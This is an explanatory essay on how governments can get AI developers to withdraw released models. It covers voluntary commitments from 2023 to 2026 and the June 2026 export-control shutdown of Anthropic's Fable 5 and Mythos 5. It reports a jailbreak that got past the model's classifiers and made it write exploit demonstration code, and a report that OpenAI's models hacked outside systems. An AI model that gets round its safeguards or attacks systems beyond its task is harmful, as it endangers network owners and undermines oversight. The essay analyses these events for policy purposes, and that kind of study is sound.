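# Voluntary and binding arrangements for withdrawing AI models at a government's request

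## What governments ask for and what AI developers have promised

Withdrawing an AI model means ending or suspending access to it, for some or all users, after it has gone into use. If a security agency learns that a model already on sale can be coaxed into writing working code for breaking into hospital networks, the agency can ask the developer to withdraw the model or order it to. Governments have only recently faced this choice. In the best-known case, in June 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, declined a US government request to withdraw two models and then obeyed an order within hours.

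A developer can refuse a withdrawal request without legal penalty but must by law obey a withdrawal order. In practice the line can blur, because officials who buy a company's products or license its exports can put commercial pressure on it to agree without issuing an order (American lawyers call this jawboning). An order needs a legal basis, which may be a statutory duty, meaning an obligation set by legislation with its own procedure and penalty, or an older power that officials apply to a new case. A request needs no legal basis, but it helps the government if the company has promised in advance to agree.

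Such a promise would be a voluntary commitment, meaning a public undertaking to a government that no court or agency can enforce as such. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have made many such commitments since 2023. Whether any of them covers withdrawal depends on the wording of a few short texts.

### What a developer can switch off

A developer can withdraw a model partly or fully. It can block some users, such as everyone in a given country or every account that fails an identity check. It can disable one capability, such as running code or answering questions about software flaws. This is a borderline case of withdrawal because the model stays in use, but it may be all the agency needs. The developer can also send requests for the new model to an older one, so customers get weaker answers instead of an error message. A full shutdown ends access for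 everyone.

Disruption increases steeply along that scale. A firm that has built its product on a model loses the product in a shutdown, but only some quality in a fallback. The milder steps also have weaknesses. Blocking foreign users doesn't stop domestic criminals, and a determined foreigner can disguise where a connection comes from. Disabling a capability works only if the developer can find it and block it reliably. A jailbreak, which gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, is evidence that the developer has not managed that. A request to "take it down" is therefore ambiguous, and a developer that offers to patch a flaw may think it has complied while the agency thinks it has refused.

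All of these steps assume a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer or its cloud partners control. Users send questions to the server and receive answers, but never hold the model itself. Whoever runs the servers can cut off one account or every user worldwide, and can restore access just as easily if the alarm proves false. The main complication is that cloud companies often sell the same model from their own data centres, so they have to act too.

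Open-weight models are harder to withdraw because anyone can download their files and run them. The files consist mostly of weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A downloaded copy works without any contact with the developer, who usually does not know that it exists. The developer can delete the official download page and stop releasing successors, but it cannot recall the copies or the versions that other people have trained further, sometimes to remove the safeguards. In March 2023, someone put the files of LLaMA, a model Meta had offered only to approved researchers, on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown notices did not get them back. A government order would have done little better, because it could clear the large download sites but not private disks. The important decisions about an open-weight model therefore come before its release.

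### The promises, 2023 to 2026

Four texts matter most, two from the Biden years and two from 2026.

| Text | Who signed | Who checks | Promise to withdraw a released model on request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, July and September 2023 | July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Nobody named | None. Nearest: sharing information about dangers with governments |
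| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | At first 16 companies. North America: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI. Asia: Naver, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu AI. Middle East: G42, Technology Innovation Institute. Europe: Mistral AI | The companies themselves, by publishing their safety frameworks | None. Nearest: not deploying a model whose risks exceed set thresholds |
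| Review framework under Executive Order 14409, August 2026 | Open to developers that choose to take part | The National Security Agency decides which models qualify | None in the order; the framework itself is unpublished |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, and President Trump | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company | None. Nearest: fixing the issues that the checks turn up |

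The Biden administration negotiated the 2023 commitments in two rounds. According to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, companies in the second round made many of the same promises as those in the first. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights against theft, pay or reward outsiders who reported flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish accounts of what their models can and cannot do. Finally, they agreed to work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

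That last promise comes closest to addressing the agency's problem, but it covers only sharing information. Nothing in the commitments governs what happens to a model once the company or the government has told the other about a danger. The July text's promises about particular models also applied only to ones more powerful than any then on the market, so they excluded the models people were already using. The companies intended the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and Congress has not enacted such regulations. No one was assigned to check compliance, but outside researchers later did so on their own initiative.

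The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in May 2024, went further. The signatories came from the Middle East, Europe and Asia as well as North America, and included Zhipu AI of China. Each company promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, to assess whether a model had crossed them, and to publish a safety framework explaining this before the next summit, in France. The strongest sentence in any of the four texts commits the companies, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

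There is a decent argument that the promise covers models already in use. A company serves a hosted model every day, so if it discovers after release that the risks are too high, it would break its promise by continuing. The signatories also agreed to assess risks across a model's whole life, and to deploy further only if the remaining risk stayed below the threshold. However, many people use "deploy" to mean the moment of release, and the text contains no separate step for withdrawing a model. I find the broader reading more natural for hosted models, but for open-weight models the promise can only have an effect before release.

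Even on the broader reading, the company sets the thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed them. Under the Seoul text, an agency's view that a model is too dangerous has no binding effect. If the company's own assessment puts the risk below the threshold, it can refuse a withdrawal request without breaking its commitments. Outside checks depend on disclosure, because the text gives nobody a right to inspect. Companies must tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where the information is too sensitive, and should share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

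President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on cybersecurity, on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places it in a series of orders on AI and cyber defence. Section 3 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking and to design a voluntary framework with developers. As part of the classified process, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary framework, a developer could ask whether a model in development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and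 help to choose those partners.

Everything in that framework happens before release. The order contains no procedure for a model that passes its review and proves dangerous after going on sale, and a model that is alarming only for biological reasons would not meet a test of cyber capability. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Developers can still face orders under other laws, because section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers untouched. Within days, according to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, the government was using export controls against Anthropic's latest models.

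The agencies finished the framework in August and did not publish it. On 9 September a coalition wrote to the president urging him to make it public and objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework contains an understanding about withdrawing released models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, questioned how voluntary the arrangement is, asking whether the government might use the early-access review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions from developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, took the order as a sign that models with advanced cyber skills may need closer coordination between companies and the state. Whatever the framework contains, a developer that wants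 a quick review next year has a reason to cooperate with the government this year.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" here is simply the administration's name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. Five chief executives or founders and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it alongside Trump. The fullest account of the wording, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), gives four layers of control:

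- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs

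This checking system is more elaborate than any in the earlier texts, and it covers models in use as well as models in training. Fixing a problem could mean withdrawing a model. But every layer of checking is either inside the company or works under an arrangement with it, and the government has no role in any of them. If the NSA thinks a model is dangerous and the auditor does not, the accord gives the company no reason to side with the NSA.

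Developers have continued to make pledges. On 4 December 2026, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of ten "Dumfries House Principles". The principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III and were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on UK-US relations.

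### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the September accord was "morally binding" and, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, likened it to "a constitution". Neither phrase has legal effect. A court can enforce a contract or award damages for breaking it, and an agency or prosecutor can act on a breach of a statute. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The accord therefore relies on conscience and reputation. These have some force when the other party is a president with many ways of showing displeasure, but that force depends on the relationship and varies with the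 people in it.

Trump's reasoning was partly practical. He said it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and left bad actors to the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noticed that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission. The omission is significant because the agency can sue a company that deceives consumers by breaking a public promise, which is about as close as US law comes to enforcing a voluntary pledge.

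The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they would keep to them regardless. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called the accord a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility." Basu read him as regarding the job as done. All of them were talking about controls and audits, so even a law that codified the accord word for word would not oblige anyone to withdraw a model at an agency's request.

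No published text contains a specific promise by a company to withdraw a model at a government's request, though officials speak of companies honouring such requests. They can appeal to the spirit of the Seoul thresholds or to the accord's language about fixing problems, and a company that shares their view of the danger will probably act. A company that disagrees can refuse without breaking its word, and can cite its own tests and auditors in support. The published texts also omit details that such a promise would need: which agency may ask, what evidence it must show the developer, how long the developer has to answer, what degree of withdrawal is enough, and who decides when the model can come back.

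## The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The request that Anthropic declined in June 2026 concerned two models that customers had been using for only three days.

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets organisations find and fix security flaws in their own software before attackers find them. Less than three months before the release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguard good enough for a public release of a Mythos-level model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

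Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the government approved a list of 111 organisations for the model and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The government asked Anthropic to withdraw access from one customer, a telecoms company that was apparently the same one, and Anthropic quickly did so. The White House says it had threatened export controls, while a source close to Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), says the company acted without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

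### From the warning to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud. In the days after the release, Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of the safeguards. The model pointed out flaws in software and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic, and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the government on Thursday 11 June.

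Accounts differ on how Amazon came to warn the government about the model. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised the issue on a call about something else, and officials referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

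On Friday 12 June, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* lists Bessent, the commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross among those involved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass of the safeguards, not a general one. According to Digital Today, Bessent told Amodei directly that this was the wrong decision. Officials also set a 90-minute deadline for taking the models down.

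Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which cites a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power, which comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Lawyers dispute whether it covers models that people only use remotely.

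The department could act in an afternoon partly because it consulted so few people. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, later told a House committee that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026).

Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. Developers found automated jobs stopped partway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The outage also led to a customer lawsuit.

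### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before making the models available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. It did not order a shutdown, but the restriction on foreign nationals caused one. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export", so the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and applied to a German engineer in Chicago as it did to one in Berlin.

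A company that hosts a model can block connections from abroad fairly well, but that would not have cut off foreign nationals living in the United States. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic needed to know each user's nationality at the moment of use, and it had no reliable way to check. The order took effect immediately, which left no time to build an identity check, and it carried criminal penalties, which made guessing risky. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

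Officials could therefore accurately say that they had restricted only foreign access, and Anthropic could accurately say that a full shutdown was its only practical way to comply. But the 90-minute ultimatum had already been a demand to take the models down, so the shutdown is very unlikely to have surprised the people who wrote the letter.

### Two accounts of the same Friday

The administration's account of events comes mainly from an X post by Trump adviser David Sacks and from unnamed officials. Anthropic's comes from its own posts and from unnamed people close to the company.

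| | The administration | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The talks | Officials spent hours, from early Friday, asking the company to act. Export controls were "a last resort" | The government called at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes |
| The request | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details |
| The answer | Amodei refused to do either | The company disputed the danger but did not refuse to resolve the issue |
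| The flaw | Proof that users could reach dangerous hacking abilities | A narrow bypass, yielding results that other public models also give |
| The release | Anthropic knew that someone could jailbreak the model and released it anyway | The government had tested the model and approved its release |

The times matter because a "last resort" implies a real attempt at persuasion beforehand. If the 1 pm call was the first, the deadline expired at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter came. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* counts the 90 minutes from the letter, which would put the deadline just before 7 pm, about three hours before the models went offline. That fits badly with an order that took effect at once, so the 1 pm version looks more likely. Long talks would still have been possible, because more than four hours passed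 between 1 pm and the letter, and Amodei was on the phone to officials for part of that time. The two sides may be describing some of the same calls. Only the words "early Friday" conflict with Anthropic's version, and it would take phone records to settle that.

Nobody disputes that Anthropic left the models up until the order came, but accounts differ on whether it also refused to repair them. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was "no, we're not going to do anything". In its public statement that night, the company argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial model and said it was working to restore access, which is consistent with a slightly milder position. Anthropic probably could not have made a lasting repair in 90 minutes, since the eventual fix was a newly trained classifier. It could have paused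 access, however, and the administration's complaint is strongest on that point. One source close to the administration's thinking said none of this would have happened had Anthropic "moved to fix or pause access".

Anthropic's complaint about missing details is only partly convincing, because it lacked a formal explanation more than it lacked information. The letter named who the government feared would obtain the models but, by Anthropic's account, gave no specifics of the security concern, which is poor notice for an order with criminal penalties. However, Amazon had already told Anthropic about the flaw, company officials were arguing about Amazon's findings during the calls, and by that evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order.

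Anthropic has published far more than the government about how dangerous the flaw was. In its first statement, it described a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. In the later post, it added the demonstration code and reported that every other model it tried could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the Amazon report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion and said the researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders ask every day. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The letter is more independent support, since Anthropic ran the tests itself and chose Moussouris as a reviewer, but the signatories may not have seen the report.

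The administration's evidence is harder to assess. According to Digital Today, the administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, but it is unclear whether the NSA agreed. The agency reportedly pushed for controls before the release, but that push concerned the spread of Mythos and came before Amazon had found anything, so it doesn't show what the NSA thought of Amazon's findings. Kessler gave a different source for the judgment. Asked whether Jassy's warning had prompted the letter, Kessler replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call", and pointed to risk assessments by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original safeguards and the repaired ones and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Their view became public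 through Anthropic, but if the company reported it fairly, it fits poorly with an emergency order.

Officials also gave more than one reason for acting, with Sacks writing about the jailbreak and Lutnick about foreign military intelligence. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. If that suspicion was the real concern, patching the jailbreak might not have addressed it. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, wondered whether hostility to Anthropic was behind the order, since the company had clashed with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military uses of its models. Sacks denied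 any connection.

Accounts differ on whether the government approved the release beforehand. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government tested Fable 5 and approved its release, while Axios' source said only that the company gave notice several times and the government did not object. Administration officials accuse Anthropic of failing to "honor" the June executive order on AI and cyber security. The order was one week old at the time of the release, and Anthropic had no completed review framework to follow.

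### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal, including a shared way of judging which jailbreaks are serious.

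The first concession came on Friday 26 June and covered Mythos 5, the stronger and less guarded of the two models. Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex to a new letter. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. The nationality problem was easier to solve for Mythos 5, because the government could approve its short list of known customers by name, whereas Fable 5 was open to the general public. The Pentagon and the NSA had also not yet agreed to Fable 5's return, although other agencies already considered it safe.

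Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds followed. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the restrictions at 18 days. Although the licence requirement had gone, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign, could regain access to Mythos 5.

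Anthropic's fix was a new classifier, which the company says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government therefore accepted a fix for one known bypass, although officials had reportedly demanded unbreakable guardrails.

Anthropic also made four promises:

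- early access for government testers to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside
- quick notice to the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- dedicated teams and computing power for joint security research
- work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for testing and security

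Lutnick's letter of 30 June set out the terms for ending the controls. DW reported that Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments.

None of these undertakings, as published, commits a developer to withdraw a model when the government asks. The closest is Anthropic's plan to begin preliminary countermeasures immediately against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids. Anthropic proposes to judge severity with a scoring system that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A bypass would score low if weaker models can do what it enables. Anthropic judges that the flaw that led to the withdrawal would have scored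 low. A similar disagreement could therefore recur, but both sides would now know that Commerce is willing to send the letter. The undertakings are voluntary in form, but the department has tied a licensing threat to them.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the same Friday that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners that the government had approved (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). OpenAI staged the release at the government's request and called this stage a limited preview. In a blog post that Axios quoted, the company opposed making such a process "the long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad.

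OpenAI gave up less than officials had asked of Anthropic. Delaying GPT-5.6 disrupted no customer's product because nobody was using it yet, whereas Anthropic would have had to recall a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The Fable 5 order was also still in force when OpenAI made its decision. Two weeks earlier, a person familiar with that order had told Axios that "Companies will not screw with the White House", and an administration official had said that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government. In July, when asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler said that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

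The GPT-5.6 release is therefore weak evidence that requests work by themselves. The telecoms case is hardly stronger, because the White House says it had threatened export controls there too. Anthropic's refusal on 12 June is the clearest example of how a developer responds when it thinks the danger is small and complying would be expensive. Even that request came with a deadline and, by the afternoon, notice that export controls were coming.

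### How far one case can carry an argument

In the June 2026 episode, a US developer declined a request from cabinet-level officials to withdraw a model, so policymakers cannot assume that companies will always agree. The episode also showed that a government can get a hosted model taken offline the same day without a law written for that purpose, provided that the company complies before disputing the order, as Anthropic did.

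The withdrawal reveals little about who was right. Because the models were withdrawn, nobody can know what attackers would have done with Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July, and the absence of a disaster in the three days before does not show what would have happened. Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that this bypass added little to what attackers could already do, but it is not evidence about the next bypass, which could be worse and which Anthropic would again be the first to assess.

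Several features of the case may not recur. The developer and the government distrusted each other before the first call. The executive order was ten days old, and its framework had not been written. The government used an export rule, which is why the withdrawal affected every customer. A statute that let officials suspend a model or a single capability directly might have done less damage. A developer on better terms with the White House might have paused for a weekend without being told to, and one with deeper grievances might have gone to court. The case also does not bear on open-weight models, which no developer can switch off.

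## The case for voluntary cooperation

Three weeks before the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic, President Trump was about to sign an order creating his administration's most formal process yet for examining models like Mythos before release. Participation would have been voluntary, but David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March, helped persuade him not to sign it.

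Sacks, a venture capitalist who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, is the most prominent American defender of soft law, meaning standards and promises with no legal force. His allies agree with him to varying degrees. The White House science office wrote that overseeing every new model would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", in a post reproduced in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The companies behind September's accord wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026). Yet one of them, OpenAI, had asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements less than three weeks earlier, in Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Signing the accord therefore does not show that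 a company prefers promises to law. Two legal scholars, Frazier and Rozenshtein, defend a voluntary review process in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) but want Congress to put AI policy on a stable footing.

### The draft order of May 2026

The draft executive order let developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before releasing them to other partners. Officials had argued over it for weeks. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead in testing models, and the intelligence agencies wanted to take over that role, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president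 was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". More than 60 of Trump's political supporters, including Steve Bannon, urged him to make testing compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the voluntary version.

Trump planned to sign the order on Thursday 21 May. Sacks had indicated that week that he would not object, but the night before the ceremony he began to raise concerns and took them to the president. The Washington Post reported calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as well, though Musk denies playing a part (The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*). The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

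Sacks reportedly argued that AI companies were already cooperating with the government, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary framework would one day become mandatory, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Trump repeated the point about China to reporters.

Sacks worried about a mandatory regime even though he knew the draft order contained a clause stating that it did not authorise any licensing or preclearance, Tech Policy Press reports. The signed order kept that clause. His concern makes more sense as a prediction about institutions than as a reading of the text. After a few years of voluntary reviews, the agencies would have staff, tests and a threshold for dangerous models, and companies would be used to submitting their models, so a later administration would only have to make the reviews compulsory.

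Frazier and Rozenshtein replied within days that cancelling the order did not keep the government out of AI. They argued that officials would still get access through back channels, setting the terms case by case, an alternative that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has called "opaque and essentially lawless." Frazier and Rozenshtein also predicted that a government without an orderly process would overreach when a threat arrived.

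Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some officials had pushed for a mandatory framework, but Sacks secured a voluntary one that covers only advanced models and has a 30-day review period. Tech companies had asked for 14 days (CGTN). Sacks called the shorter 30-day period a "game changer" because laboratories could take part without delaying a release. He also wrote that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, but this overstates the clause, which covers only one section and does not affect other laws.

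Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Sacks had feared that the voluntary framework would lead to compulsion, but that framework did not yet exist. Frazier and Rozenshtein's prediction was closer, although officials were responding to a reported flaw rather than an attack. Sacks's fear could still come true. In August he described voluntary standards as a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI" (Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026)), referring to the industry-run body that polices American stockbrokers, which most brokers must by law join. By late September the White House was considering whether to make its own accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

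### What developers know and will tell

Sacks and his allies were mostly arguing about tests before release, and their arguments apply unevenly to withdrawal. One that applies well concerns information. The developer has the usage logs, knows how the safeguards work and can rerun an alleged jailbreak within minutes, so an official judging whether a flaw is serious depends on the developer to be frank. If anything the company reports can become evidence for a penalty, its lawyers will advise it to report as little as possible. The May draft accordingly offered developers confidentiality and limits on how the government could use what they shared.

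Experience in aviation suggests that developers could be frank with a government that has binding powers. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots about their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator, which can ground aircraft, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports promptly. A statute on AI could likewise protect what developers disclose and still let officials order a withdrawal.

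Sacks's other views are also hard to reconcile with the argument. In September he endorsed a post by Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who wrote that AI companies could face civil or even criminal cases over unsafe models (凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg interview). A company that expects a lawsuit has reason to keep quiet whether or not a regulator can fine it.

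Companies also don't always act on what they know. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In June, Amazon gave the warning rather than Anthropic, but this is weaker evidence because Anthropic had barely had time to report anything.

A voluntary request also needs no legal finding. An official can act on a suspicion, or on intelligence too secret to show a court, ask for something small such as cutting off one customer, and drop the matter if the suspicion proves wrong. This approach may have worked in the disputed case of the telecoms company.

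However, the official still has to persuade the company. In June the two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak must be to raise an alarm, and a source told Axios that such a measure might have prevented the export controls (Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026)). A formal finding would also record what the danger was and what would end the restriction, which protects the company and lets outsiders judge the decision later. But an order may not include such a record, as Anthropic's complaint about Lutnick's letter suggests.

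### Definitions that age, and the race with China

A law about dangerous models has to define which models it covers. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked, set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As training methods improve, smaller runs produce the same abilities, so a fixed threshold begins to miss dangerous models while still covering harmless ones. The June order avoids this problem by leaving the threshold to classified tests that the National Security Agency can revise. Sacks said the order should cover a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not an update from Opus 4.7 to 4.8. That distinction would be hard to write into a statute.

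But a statute does not need to contain the number. Congress could define the danger by what a model can do and let an agency decide how to measure it, which is roughly what OpenAI means by "capability-based" regulation. Informal arrangements have not treated similar models alike either. Kahn noted that in May, GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos in tests by OpenAI and by Britain's AI Security Institute, yet the government scrutinised the expansion of access to Mythos much more closely. Definitions also matter less for withdrawal than for review before release, because officials considering a withdrawal are looking at one model with an alleged flaw. Congress would still have to specify how serious a flaw must be to justify withdrawal.

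The argument about China has had the most influence on Trump. In August Sacks wrote that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while Chinese competitors, free of the same constraints, moved ahead, and that AI was "too powerful to centralize". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had already pointed out that developers once released six models within three months, a pace that would strain any review office. The president's science council made the related argument that Chinese and other models would be capable of advanced hacking within six months anyway, so the government should harden American systems instead of constraining American companies.

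Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and AI-generated content, and that America won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material fairly strictly. Dario Amodei answered that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic favours rules that burden the largest developers and exempt smaller ones. These replies show that a country can regulate a technology and still lead in it, but not that a 90-day wait would be harmless. Frazier and Rozenshtein think the benefits of a wait outweigh the harm, but accept that the harm is real.

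Withdrawal is different because a power to withdraw models does not delay releases. It harms competitiveness when officials use it. During the June shutdown some customers moved to cheaper Chinese models, and the British government later began to assess how losing access to American models would harm it, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn cites. Those customers would also have lost Fable 5 if Anthropic had agreed to the request. Competition with China is therefore mainly a reason to withdraw models rarely. It is a reason to oppose a legal duty only if officials would order withdrawals more often than they would request them, or if foreign buyers would avoid American models for fear of such orders.

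### The cooperation that already exists

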